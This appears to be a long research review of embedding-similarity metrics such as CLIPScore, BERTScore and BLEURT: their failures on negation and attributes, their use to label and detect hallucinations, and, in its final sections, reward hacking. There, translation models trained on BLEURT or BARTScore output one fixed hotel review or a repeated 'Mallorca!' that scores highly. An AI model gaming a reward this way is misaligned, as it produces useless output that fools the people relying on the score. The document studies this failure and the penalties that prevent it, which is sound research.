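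In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale with NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples covering photographs, videos and medical images. Models had to find images that contain one thing but not another, and to choose the right caption from several that may contain negations. They often did no better than guessing. Kang and colleagues tested the version of CLIP that CLIPScore uses on two of the multiple-choice sets, and it got 39.2% and 38.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

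CLIPScore handles negation poorly partly because people rarely describe a photograph by listing what isn't in it. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions used to train models like CLIP contain a negation. It also describes an "affirmation bias", a tendency to treat negated and affirmative captions alike. During training, a caption with the word "dog" nearly always belongs to an image with a dog, so the word moves the caption's vector toward pictures of dogs whether or not "no" comes before it. Search engines built on CLIP have the same fault. Kang and colleagues note that a search for "not a yellow coat" brings up yellow coats.

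### Is the shared space itself to blame?

Kang and colleagues argue that training cannot fix these failures, because they result from representing each image and caption as a single vector and comparing the vectors by cosine similarity. In the abstract, they claim that no embedding space of this kind can correctly represent any two of basic content, attributes, spatial relations and negation. In the body of the paper, they argue more narrowly that a space that correctly represents basic content cannot also correctly represent any of the other three.

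The vector for an image of a car and a ball should be close to the vectors for a car and for a ball, and far from those for everything else. If the vectors of all objects sum to roughly zero, the best direction for the image vector is that of car + ball, halfway between the two.

Now add colors. A red car should stay closer to other cars than to a ball, so its vector has to be the car vector with a small shift, and the shift should point toward "red". The same reasoning applies to the ball. Leaving out the scaling factors, the vectors for two different images are:

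red car and black ball = (car + red) + (ball + black)

black car and red ball = (car + black) + (ball + red)

Both sums contain the same four terms, so the two images get the same vector. Any caption has the same cosine similarity to both images, even if it is true of only one.

The argument about negation is similar. Kang and colleagues require "not a car" to be less similar to "car" than any other text is, and they conclude that its vector must be the exact opposite, −car. They also require "not a car" and "not a ball" to be more similar to each other than "car" and "ball" are, because most things are neither cars nor balls. But reversing two vectors doesn't change the angle between them:

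cos(−car, −ball) = cos(car, ball)

The two requirements therefore contradict each other. For spatial relations, the derived conflict is between the shifts needed to represent an object's location and those needed to represent its relation to another object.

This explains well why a space that just adds concepts together would fail, but it doesn't prove that every cosine space must. The requirement about basic content is only that an image of a car and a ball be closer to "car" than to, say, "tree". Many positions satisfy that, and the proof considers only the best one. The proof also assumes that "red" shifts every object in the same direction, apart from random noise. If an encoder gave red cars a direction of their own, the two images would have different vectors. A caption metric also only needs "no car" to score lower than "car" when the image contains a car and higher when it doesn't,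 which doesn't require "no car" to be the opposite of "car".

Experiments also suggest that training matters. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that CLIP's embeddings contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, and that further training on top of them makes this information usable for matching images with captions. Training on attributes left spatial reasoning at about CLIP's level (31% on one test for both), but training on spatial examples improved it. *SpaceVLM* (2025) keeps CLIP's embedding space but represents a negated description as a region rather than a single point.

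The clearest evidence comes from captions that name the wrong objects. When Liu and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 further on captions like those in OHD-Caps, its accuracy rose from 14.3% to 82.5%, even though it still compares one vector per image with one vector per caption. Oh and Hwang got a large improvement without training by also scoring each noun separately. These results don't disprove the argument about attributes and negation, but they show that some of CLIPScore's worst failures have other causes.

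### Do newer encoders do better?

Newer encoders are better at detecting wrong objects. On OHD-Caps, the best version of SigLIP, a Google model similar to CLIP but trained with a different formula, scored 39.6%, compared with 14.3% for ViT-B/32. BLIP2, a larger model that doesn't rely on a plain cosine, scored 48.7%, so it still chose a caption labeled false about half the time.

The improvement doesn't extend to attributes, positions and negation. Kang and colleagues tested ViT-B/32 and a version of SigLIP on several benchmarks:

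| Benchmark | What the model has to get right | CLIP ViT-B/32 | SigLIP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind | attributes | 22.2% | 13.3% | 25% |
| Natural Colors | attributes | 71.3% | 53.6% | 50% |
| ARO | attributes | 61.3% | 48.4% | 50% |
| What's Up | positions | 31.9% | 26.0% | 25% |
| COCO spatial questions | positions | 47.0% | 47.4% | 50% |
| NegBench (COCO) | negation | 39.2% | 26.3% | 25% |

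SigLIP did worse than the older model on five of the six and about the same on the other.

Training can improve some of these results, but the gains don't always carry over to other benchmarks. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) improved SigLIP's result on SugarCrepe by 7.67% with a method that focuses on individual concepts in ordinary captions. It also used SugarCrepe++, a stricter benchmark in which two differently worded true captions for each image must both score higher than a false one. Models trained on specially made false captions did substantially worse on SugarCrepe++. Similarly, in the tests on text, a reworded true sentence often scored lower than a false one that kept the original wording.

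*CompoSET* (2026) tested 22 encoders that score captions by cosine similarity, using captions that differ by a single controlled edit. The encoders included SigLIP-2, MetaCLIP-2, several models trained specifically to notice such edits, and Jina-embeddings-v4, which is built on a generative vision-language model but still reduces each image and each caption to one vector. All 22 scored at or below chance, although most scored above chance on most earlier benchmarks. Larger models did only modestly better. Replacing CLIP with a newer encoder is therefore unlikely, by itself, to make CLIPScore a reliable check on the details of a caption.

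## Can similarity separate correct answers from fabricated ones?

Similarity scores separate correct answers from fabricated ones well when the fabricated answers are about something else, but poorly when they are plausible answers to the same question. Having known false answers to compare with helps, but not enough to match a model trained to judge truth. Researchers who test hallucination detectors still often use similarity to decide which answers count as true, so its mistakes carry over into their results.

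### Comparing an answer with true and false references

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions, has a partial remedy for the high similarity between a true reference and a false answer on the same topic. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote several true and several false reference answers to each question. One way to grade a model's answer a is to compare it with both sets:

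score(a) = maxₜ sim(a, t) − max_f sim(a, f)

Here t runs over the true references and f over the false ones. If the answer is closer to a true reference than to any false one, the score is positive and the answer counts as true.

One of the questions is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A true reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered that you may develop arthritis. Suppose, for illustration, that this answer has a similarity of 0.60 to the true reference and 0.90 to a false reference about arthritis. Subtracting the second number from the first gives a score of −0.30, so the answer counts as false. Both references are about knuckles, which raises both similarities by about the same amount, so the subtraction mostly removes the effect of the shared topic.

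Lin and colleagues tried three measures of similarity. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, BLEURT is a version of BERT trained to predict human ratings of a text against a reference, and GPT-3-Sim is a version of GPT-3 trained to predict whether two answers mean the same thing. None is a plain cosine between embeddings, but BLEURT and GPT-3-Sim were trained for this kind of comparison, so BERTScore would probably not have done better. Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that classifies an answer to a question as true or false.

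The table gives the share of answers on which each method agreed with a human verdict. The first column of figures is for a rule that labels every answer false.

| Who answered | Always "false" | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-3-Sim | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3 | 79.6% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 96.2% |
| Largest GPT-3, prompted to be truthful | 41.9% | 91.9% | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
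| Largest GPT-3, prompted to be untruthful | 87.5% | 84.8% | 82.3% | 83.4% | 93.6% |
| Smallest GPT-3 | 63.2% | 65.7% | 64.3% | 61.7% | 90.2% |
| A person | 6.0% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 89.5% |

Across all 19 combinations of model and prompt in the study, BLEURT averages 73.7%, ROUGE-1 72.1% and GPT-judge 89.9%. Labeling every answer false averages 61.7%.

BLEURT scored 90.8% on the largest GPT-3, but that model's errors were unusually easy to match. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to elicit false answers from it, and it tended to repeat the misconceptions they expected. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest version gave a rambling answer about mirrors reflecting light. A false reference helps only if someone anticipated the falsehood, which is probably why BLEURT was hardly better than the always-false rule on the smallest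 GPT-3. BLEURT probably scored 94.1% on the truthful prompt for a different reason. More than a third of those answers were true but uninformative, and a stock reply such as "I have no comment" is easy to recognize.

The results for the human respondent, who answered 94% of the questions truthfully, are more worrying. BLEURT agreed with the human verdict on only 72.1% of these answers. Since just 6% were false, at least 22 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement must come from true answers that BLEURT called false, which is nearly a quarter of the true answers. A careful respondent whose wording differs from the references would look much less truthful than they are.

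GPT-judge had an advantage because its training data included labelled answers to all 817 questions. Lin and colleagues tested it on answers from model families excluded from its training data, but not on new questions, and they intended it only for TruthfulQA. It also had trouble with long answers and tended to reject ones that were heavily qualified or mixed true and false statements.

### Recognizing two answers that mean the same thing

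If the correct answer is known, a grader only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing. Embeddings have an advantage here over counts of matching words, which give no credit for "ultraviolet" when the reference is "UV".

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, measured this advantage on pairs of short answers. In 942 pairs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, both answers came from people who had answered the same question about a passage. Risch and colleagues rated each pair as different, approximately similar or equivalent. Another 3,658 pairs came from NQ-open, a set of real search queries, and matched a reference with a model's answer that other researchers had marked as wrong, possibly correct or definitely correct. These are the Pearson correlations with the human ratings:

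| Metric | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, some shared words | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, some shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (F1) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Cosine of sentence embeddings | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Risch and colleagues propose semantic answer similarity (SAS), a metric that doesn't compare separate embeddings. It is a cross-encoder, a network that reads both answers together and outputs a rating. In one example, the reference answer for the number of plant species in the Amazon is "40,000" and the model's answer is "tens of thousands". The answers share no words, but SAS gives them 0.55, close to the human rating of 0.50.

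On the SQuAD pairs, the cosine of two sentence embeddings also did well. On pairs with some shared words, its correlation was 0.69, about the same as the 0.68 between two human raters. This is the best case for grading answers by similarity, but it is narrow because both answers in each pair came from people who had read the passage. The test therefore covers equivalence and contains no fabrications.

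The correlations fell by about half on the NQ-open pairs, which include a model's wrong answers. When the paired answers shared some words, the cosine did about as well as counting those words (0.38 against 0.37). On the 85% or so of pairs that shared no words, the cosine's correlation was only 0.23. A wrong answer that names a different year or singer tends to have an embedding close to the right answer's.

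### Fabricated biographies

A model can invent more in a longer answer while staying on topic. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 language models about 4,685 people, software tools, papers and other named things. Each prompt contained the name and a short description, such as a person's role, employer and field. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the answers with correct profiles. It counted a subject as recognized if the answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that the tested model could not have guessed or copied from the prompt.

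Li and Shi also computed the cosine similarity between each answer and the correct profile. It averaged 0.88 for the 84,518 answers that showed recognition and 0.80 for the 43,831 that didn't, excluding refusals. The two groups' scores overlapped so heavily that Li and Shi concluded no cutoff could separate them.

Their explanation is that a made-up biography of a computer scientist still resembles a real one about the same subfield. The prompt makes this easier by supplying the field. A model with no information about a mathematician who works on differential equations can still write a fluent paragraph about differential equations. The judge and the similarity score differed most on confidently worded, entirely invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names.

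How much a gap of 0.08 helps depends on how widely the scores vary within each group. If both groups followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.04, the ROC AUC would be 92%, which would make similarity a fairly good detector. With a standard deviation of 0.08, it would be 76%, so the answer for an unrecognized subject would outscore the answer for a recognized one almost a quarter of the time. The heavy overlap suggests that the standard deviation is closer to 0.08.

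However, the two groups don't cleanly separate correct answers from fabricated ones. An answer counted as showing recognition if it contained just one correct fact, so it could also contain several inventions. The other group includes vague answers that only elaborated on the prompt. Some overlap would therefore remain even if similarity measured accuracy perfectly.

### Comparing an answer with retrieved documents

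Many systems look up documents and then answer from them, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. A developer can compare each answer with those documents, so no reference answer is needed. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a filter of this kind. Its score is the average of three parts, and a higher score means a more suspicious answer:

- 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any retrieved document;
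- 1 minus the probability that the documents entail the answer's least supported sentence;
- the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents.

Sinha chose the cutoff by conformal prediction, which guarantees a detection rate without assuming any particular distribution of scores. The method ranks a set of known hallucinations by score. With 599 of them and a target of 95%, the cutoff is the 30th-lowest score, because (599 + 1) × 0.05 = 30. The filter flags everything at or above the cutoff. If new hallucinations come from the same distribution as the known ones, it will catch at least 95% of them on average.

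The guarantee doesn't cover faithful answers, so a filter that flagged every answer would satisfy it. The filter is useful only if it flags few faithful answers.

| Dataset | Where the errors come from | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped answers between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 wrote biographies | 96.5% | 50% |
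| RAGTruth | six models answered questions, summarized texts and described data | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote wrong answers | 94.5% | 100% |

Sinha swapped answers within the same broad topic, but each one still answered a different question. On Natural Questions, swapped answers averaged 0.493 and faithful ones 0.110, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. A developer who tested the filter only on this dataset would think it was nearly perfect.

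On HaluEval, the hallucinations averaged 0.332 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the faithful answers averaged 0.302 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, these figures are enough to estimate the ROC AUC:

Φ((0.332 − 0.302) / √(0.14² + 0.12²)) = Φ(0.163) ≈ 0.56

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. So the filter would do only slightly better than guessing on HaluEval.

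At the cutoffs that Sinha tried, the filter did even worse than this suggests, and worse than flagging answers at random. At one cutoff, it caught 91% of the hallucinations but also flagged 99.5% of the faithful answers. At another, it caught 81% and flagged 90%. Length may be part of the reason. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate hallucination detectors, finds that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer than its correct ones. A full sentence about the document's subject can be more similar to the document than a correct answer of one or two words.

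### How far does Sinha's result reach?

The false-alarm rates look extreme partly because Sinha requires the filter to catch 95% of hallucinations. If the scores of faithful and hallucinated answers follow bell curves of equal width, even a metric with a respectable ROC AUC of 80% would flag about two thirds of the faithful answers at that detection rate. By the same calculation, the RAGTruth result corresponds to a ROC AUC of about 62%, and the WikiBio result to about 90%.

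This makes the filter look weak on RAGTruth and fairly good on WikiBio, but neither figure is precise because both tests had few faithful answers. The RAGTruth test included only 65, and WikiBio has about 19, since 92% of its 238 biographies contain hallucinations. Sinha reports that the filter classified 91.6% of the biographies correctly, but flagging every biography would have been correct about 92% of the time.

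HaluEval collected its errors by instructing ChatGPT to write wrong answers and keeping the most plausible ones, though Sinha describes them as real hallucinations. Errors collected this way can show that a filter can fail completely, but not how often it would fail on mistakes a model makes while trying to answer correctly. RAGTruth is better for estimating that rate because its errors arose while models were doing ordinary tasks.

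Embedding similarity and entailment both did poorly on HaluEval, although Sinha blames the failure on semantic similarity. The cosine alone flagged every faithful answer, even with OpenAI's large embedding model, and so did the entailment part of the score. A combination of two entailment models flagged 57% of the faithful answers. Entailment had clearly beaten BERTScore on older summaries and factual claims. One possible reason it did poorly here is that Sinha's entailment score leaves out the question. Suppose a document names a film's director and its lead actor, and the question asks who directed it. If the model gives the actor's name, the document neither supports nor contradicts that name unless the question is included.

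Sinha also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each answer was faithful to its document. It wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful answers, and Sinha concludes that reasoning can solve the task. But it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the embedding filter, set to catch the same share, would flag about 78% of the faithful answers, so the judge is clearly better at that level. The test doesn't show whether the judge could catch 95% without many more false alarms. The judge also wasn't given the question, which may have made some errors impossible to detect.

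Sinha's explanation that the score points in the opposite direction on WikiBio doesn't fit the data. Hallucinated biographies do score higher than faithful ones (0.162 against 0.066), but hallucinations also score higher on HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302), by a smaller margin.

Sinha treats the supposed reversal as a sign of two types of hallucination. In this account, GPT-3 strayed from its sources in ways that embeddings can detect, while newer models, trained on human feedback, make plausible errors that embeddings miss. This may be true, but comparing WikiBio and HaluEval provides only weak evidence for it, because the two datasets also differ in task and HaluEval selected its errors for plausibility.

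### What happens when similarity decides which answers are true

To train or test a hallucination detector, researchers need to know which of thousands of answers are wrong. Human checking is expensive, so many researchers label each answer correct or wrong based on its similarity to a reference.

In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) used embedding similarity to label a model's answers for a detector that looks for signs of uncertainty in them. They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, answer questions from seven benchmarks. They counted an answer as correct if its sentence embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of any reference answer, and as a hallucination otherwise.

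Such a rule can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. In Cao's polar bear example, one model scored the negation at 0.94 and the paraphrase at 0.82, so a cutoff of 0.85 would accept the negation and reject the paraphrase.

Valjakka and colleagues measured how often labels of this kind are wrong. They had people check 900 answers that three models gave to questions from three benchmarks. For each model, they chose the BERTScore cutoff that best matched the human verdicts on two thirds of the answers, then applied it to the remaining third. They repeated this until every answer had a label.

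Even with these tuned cutoffs, BERTScore mislabelled 269 of the 900 answers, or 30%. It labelled 146 correct answers as hallucinations and 123 hallucinations as correct. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. BERTScore's kappa with the human labels was between 0.32 and 0.49, depending on which model had answered, while two people who labelled the same answers had a kappa of 0.81 with each other.

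The overall hallucination rate can be close to correct even when many individual labels are wrong. For Llama-3-8B's answers, the rate based on BERTScore was within half a percentage point of the rate based on human labels. But BERTScore wrongly rejected 50 answers and wrongly accepted 51, so a third of its labels were wrong.

Language models acting as judges did better when given the right instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 mislabelled 112 answers, or 12%, when prompted to reject only contradictions and false details. GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral-7B when prompted to reject anything that the reference didn't support. With the other prompt, it rejected 40.

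An entailment model with a standard cutoff of 0.5 had the same problem as the stricter prompt. It rejected 468 of the 499 correct answers because a short reference can't entail details that the answer adds.

### How wrong labels make a detector look better

Random label errors would usually make a good detector look worse than it is. But label errors can make a detector look better when whatever causes them also raises the detector's score.

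The detector in *BEACON* uses 31 signals, several of which are themselves embedding similarities. One compares the model's direct answer with the answer it gives after reasoning step by step, and others compare repeated answers to the same question. Wordy answers may vary more between attempts, and they tend to be less similar to short references. A detector that measured only wordiness could then predict the labels fairly well without detecting false statements.

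*The Illusion of Progress* found this kind of distortion in labels based on ROUGE-L. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. On Mistral's answers to NQ-open, its ROC AUC was 85.2% with ROUGE-L labels and 58.4% with GPT-4o-mini labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure, but relative to the original 85.2%, the drop is 31%. The scores of some other detectors changed little, and a few rose.

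Length again seems to be the main cause. Answers of more than 100 tokens nearly always fell below the ROUGE-L cutoff, whether or not they were correct. Several detectors also correlated strongly with length, one of them at 0.83 and 0.89 for the two models in the study. When *The Illusion of Progress* lengthened answers by repeating sentences, a detector's ROC AUC on NQ-open rose from 85.2% to 96.4%.

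Replacing ROUGE with BERTScore probably wouldn't solve the problem. Measured against GPT-4o-mini's labels, BERTScore had ROC AUCs of 77% and 73% for the two models, below ROUGE's 88% and 83%. The labels are imperfect but agreed fairly well with human verdicts, with a kappa of 0.72 on 200 answers.

Another weakness of the headline result in *BEACON*, a ROC AUC of 81%, is that it pools seven benchmarks whose labeled hallucination rates differ, with 27% on one and 85% on another. Based on the published rates, a classifier given only the benchmark each question came from would reach about 78% on the pooled data. Within single benchmarks, the detector's ROC AUC ranged from 54% to 75% and averaged 63%.

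Bera and colleagues rescaled the signals separately for each benchmark, which makes that shortcut harder to use but may not remove it. They acknowledge that their cutoff is a noisy stand-in for factual correctness and suggest checking a sample of the labels by hand.

### What a ROC AUC below 50% means

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), who also built the *BEACON* detector, compared similarity with another kind of detector in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. They had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages and trained probes, small networks that read the model's internal activations, to predict whether an answer was a hallucination. On 5,000 test questions, the best probe had a ROC AUC of 86%. Three versions of cosine similarity to the reference answers each had about 41%, and a count of shared words had 42%.

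A score with a ROC AUC of 41% still contains information if it is consistently worse than guessing, because reversing it would raise the ROC AUC to 59%.

Salehmohamed and colleagues don't state whether they treated high similarity as a sign of a correct answer or of a hallucination. If they treated it as a sign of hallucination, reversing the scoring turns the 41% into 59%, slightly better than guessing. Otherwise, correct answers were less similar to the references than hallucinations were.

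Unanswerable questions could contribute to that. The passage doesn't contain an answer, so the correct response is to decline, and the dataset has no reference for these questions. If the calculation gives a correct refusal a similarity of 0 because there is nothing to compare it with, the refusal ranks below every hallucination that has some similarity to a reference.

In *BEACON*, a signal called cluster entropy had a ROC AUC of 28% on its own, which made it look like the worst single signal. Reversing it would raise the AUC to 72%, well above the 60% of the signal that Bera and colleagues call the strongest. Anyone who uses test results to choose a score's direction should confirm that direction on fresh data.

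Even at 59%, similarity would be far behind the probe's 86%, but the comparison favors the probe because the same judge, Mistral-7B, supplied the labels for both training and testing. The probe could score higher by learning Mistral-7B's labeling patterns, including its mistakes, whereas cosine similarity was not trained on those labels. Without human labels for the test answers, it isn't clear how much of the probe's lead comes from detecting hallucinations and how much from reproducing those patterns.

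Salehmohamed and colleagues also made a second set of labels, based partly on similarity, with a cutoff of 0.72 instead of the 0.85 used in *BEACON*. An answer with a similarity of 0.80 to its reference could therefore count as correct in their study and as a hallucination in *BEACON*.

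## What happens when a model is trained to raise a text-similarity score?

Training a model to raise a text-similarity score can ruin its output or leave it about as good as before, depending on the score. Translation models trained on two learned scores, BLEURT and BARTScore, produced the same useless text for hundreds of different sentences, and that text scored well. BERTScore has been less prone to this failure, partly because no single text can match every reference. Few researchers have checked how this training affects factual accuracy, but their results are more encouraging than BERTScore's weak correlation with accuracy would suggest.

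### Why training is a harder test than correlation

A correlation between a score and quality describes the outputs that a model already produces. Training the model to raise the score makes high-scoring outputs more common, whatever the reason for their high scores. A flaw that raises the score can therefore end up in most of the output, even if it was too rare to affect the correlation before training.

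In the definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, a proxy S only has to correlate with the true quality Q among the outputs of a base model, such as the model before this training. That correlation is

r = E_base[ (S − S̄)/σ_S × (Q − Q̄)/σ_Q ]

Here S̄ and Q̄ are averages, σ_S and σ_Q are standard deviations, and E_base is an average over the base model's outputs. Outputs that the base model hardly ever produces have almost no effect on r, even if their scores don't match their quality at all.

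Suppose that the correlation r between score and quality is 0.80 on ordinary outputs, but one output in 10,000 is five standard deviations below average in quality and five above average in score. Including it lowers r by less than 0.005, which researchers would be very unlikely to notice in a validation study. If each training step doubled the odds of that output, after 14 steps it would make up more than half of the model's outputs.

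The usual protection is to penalize the model for moving away from the base model. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the score minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true quality. The penalty has to be stronger when the score correlates more weakly with true quality. BERTScore correlates only weakly with the factual accuracy of summaries, so a model trained on it would have to stay close to the base model.

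The form of the penalty also matters. The common choice, KL divergence, adds p × ln(p/q) for each output, where q is the output's old probability and p its new one. An output that goes from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2 adds 0.35, and one that goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 adds 4.3. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the chi-squared divergence, which adds p²/q for each output (minus a constant for the whole sum). The first output then adds 1 and the second adds 2,500, which makes it much harder for a rare output to become common. In their experiments, the chi-squared penalty often led to better results on the true objective than KL divergence.

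### Minimum-risk training

Ordinary training teaches a translation model to reproduce the reference translation word by word. In minimum-risk training, the model proposes several translations of a sentence, a metric scores each one, and training shifts probability toward those with high scores. The quantity to minimize is the expected loss, or risk:

Risk(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | x; θ) × Δ(ŷ, y)

Here x is a source sentence, y its reference translation, ŷ a candidate translation and θ the model's parameters. P is the probability the model assigns to the candidate, and Δ is the loss, for example 1 minus the metric's score. The inner sum should cover every possible translation, but that is impossible, so in practice it covers a short list of candidates whose probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

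Suppose a model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected score is 0.35 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.71, so the risk is 0.29. A training step favors candidates that score above 0.71, here only the third. If the probabilities become 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the risk falls to 0.17. The calculation uses only each candidate's probability and score, so if the third candidate is nonsense that scores well, the model learns to write nonsense.

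### The same hotel review for hundreds of sentences

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this method to compare six metrics. They first trained ordinary models to translate German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English. They then fine-tuned each model on one metric at a time, with 12 candidate translations per sentence, and kept the version that scored highest on that metric.

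The table shows results for translations from English into German. COMET and UniTE are newer metrics trained to predict human ratings. Yan and colleagues used two versions of UniTE, and the table includes the one that compares the translation only with the reference.

| Metric used in training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
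| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% |
| UniTE | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative, so Yan and colleagues probably used the rescaled version of BERTScore, in which zero is the average score for two unrelated sentences. If so, translations from a model trained on BLEURT scored slightly lower against their references than unrelated sentences would on average.

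For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model trained to raise BLEURT wrote the same short German hotel review instead of a translation. The review praises the location and the "hilfehilfsbereit" staff (a garbled word that means something like "help-helpful"). For another 386 sentences, the model wrote the same review with one extra capital letter. BLEURT gives this text 0.87 when the reference is "123", 0.90 when it is "a", and 0.83 when it is "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a text a universal translation because it scores well whatever the reference is.

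They traced the review to the translation model's training data, which contains many similar hotel reviews, so the model could produce such sentences easily. They suspect that BLEURT does not penalize these sentences because its own training data came from the same sources.

BARTScore failed in a different way. When Yan and colleagues trained the German-to-English model to raise its BARTScore, the most common output was "Mallorca!" repeated about twenty times.

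### How the three scores differ

BERTScore is the only one of the three that works purely by comparing embeddings, with no training on human ratings. Its F1 depends on matches in both directions, so a fixed text can't match every reference well.

BLEURT takes the translation and the reference together as input and outputs a score. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) reports that BLEURT's developers first trained it to predict other metrics, including BLEU and BERTScore, and then to predict human ratings of translations. Its design doesn't force the score to depend on the reference. BLEURT has to learn that dependence from examples, and few of the human-rated ones will have presented something like a hotel review as a translation of "123".

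BARTScore is the average log probability that the language model BART assigns to each token of one text given another text. For translations into English, Yan and colleagues combined the probability of the translation given the reference with the probability of the reference given the translation. For the other translation directions, they used the probability of the translation given the source sentence.

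Repetition is easy for language models to predict, which probably explains the "Mallorca!" outputs. If the first "Mallorca!" has a log probability of −10 and each of 19 repeats has −0.1, the average is about −0.6. That beats a good translation that averages −1.0 because each of its words is somewhat surprising. Yan and colleagues also trained a model to raise only the probability of the reference given the translation. The model learned to add a meaningless ending to otherwise correct translations, because the ending didn't lower the score.

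### Is BERTScore robust, or did training just stop?

BERTScore rose very little in any direction, and always peaked early:

| Direction | BERTScore training: best step | Change in BERTScore | BLEURT training: best step | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 100 | +0.7% | 5,750 | −100% |
| English to Chinese | 250 | +0.9% | 3,500 | −97% |
| English to Finnish | 250 | +0.4% | 1,400 | −51% |
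| German to English | 50 | +0.1% | 100 | −1% |
| Chinese to English | 200 | +0.8% | 550 | −7% |
| Finnish to English | 300 | +0.1% | 250 | −4% |

Training on BLEURT seriously damaged translation quality only in the three language directions where the BLEURT score kept rising for more than 1,000 steps. The same pattern holds across all 42 combinations of metric and direction. BLEU fell by at least half in the eight combinations where the training metric peaked after step 1,000, but never by more than 40% in the other 34. All eight used BLEURT or BARTScore as the training metric.

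A late peak can be a result of the damage as well as a cause. Training on any metric might do damage if it lasted long enough, and training on BERTScore might have avoided this because its best version came so early. Early in the English-to-German run, before the collapse, training on BLEURT had also improved COMET and UniTE. However, once a model finds a text that BLEURT overrates, the score keeps rising as the model uses that text more often, which can make the peak late. BERTScore's early peak means that the same procedure, starting from the same models, found nothing comparable.

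BERTScore is probably robust against universal translations, since its construction also makes that result believable. It may still reward errors that depend on the reference. If training on BERTScore had made a model slightly more likely to write a wrong number, the other metrics might not have detected it. Yan and colleagues cite evidence that COMET is insensitive to numbers and names, and they used no human raters. They also warn that a metric can improve alongside others and still not be robust, because all the metrics may share an undiscovered flaw.

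BERTScore has weaknesses that a model could exploit. He et al. scored entire articles as summaries of themselves. The copies averaged 0.332 on BERTScore recall, compared with 0.266 for human summaries. Extra text doesn't lower recall. Copying an article adds no errors to it, but doesn't summarize it.

Using F1 instead of recall adds a penalty for unmatched text, but it doesn't prevent repetition. Suppose that a summary has two sentences of equal length, whose words have average best matches of 0.95 and 0.80 in the reference. Precision is 0.875. If the model writes the better sentence three times, precision rises to 0.91 and recall stays about the same, although the summary contains nothing new. (This ignores small changes in the contextual embeddings.)

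A similarity reward can also fail when a language model, rather than an embedding, measures the similarity. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge pairs of answers and rewarded them when their criticisms resembled human ones. When the reward was recall, the models learned to write far too many criticisms. When it was F1, they learned late in training to keep repeating the same criticism.

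### Keeping the translation model close to ordinary translation

Yan and colleagues prevented the BLEURT collapse in two ways. One was to mix minimum-risk training with ordinary training on the reference words:

Loss = λ × (minimum-risk loss) + (1 − λ) × (ordinary loss)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, scores improved on the metrics trained on human ratings and stayed about the same on the others. The ordinary training resembles the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, since it pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior.

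The other method was to train on BLEURT and a second metric together. A hotel review can't score well on both BLEURT and BERTScore unless the source sentence is about a hotel. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy. Training on BLEURT alone gave 6.58 bits, the same as picking at random from about 96 sentences. Training on BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET gave 11.55 bits, the highest possible for 3,003 outputs, which means every translation was different.

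### Did people prefer translations trained on BLEURT?

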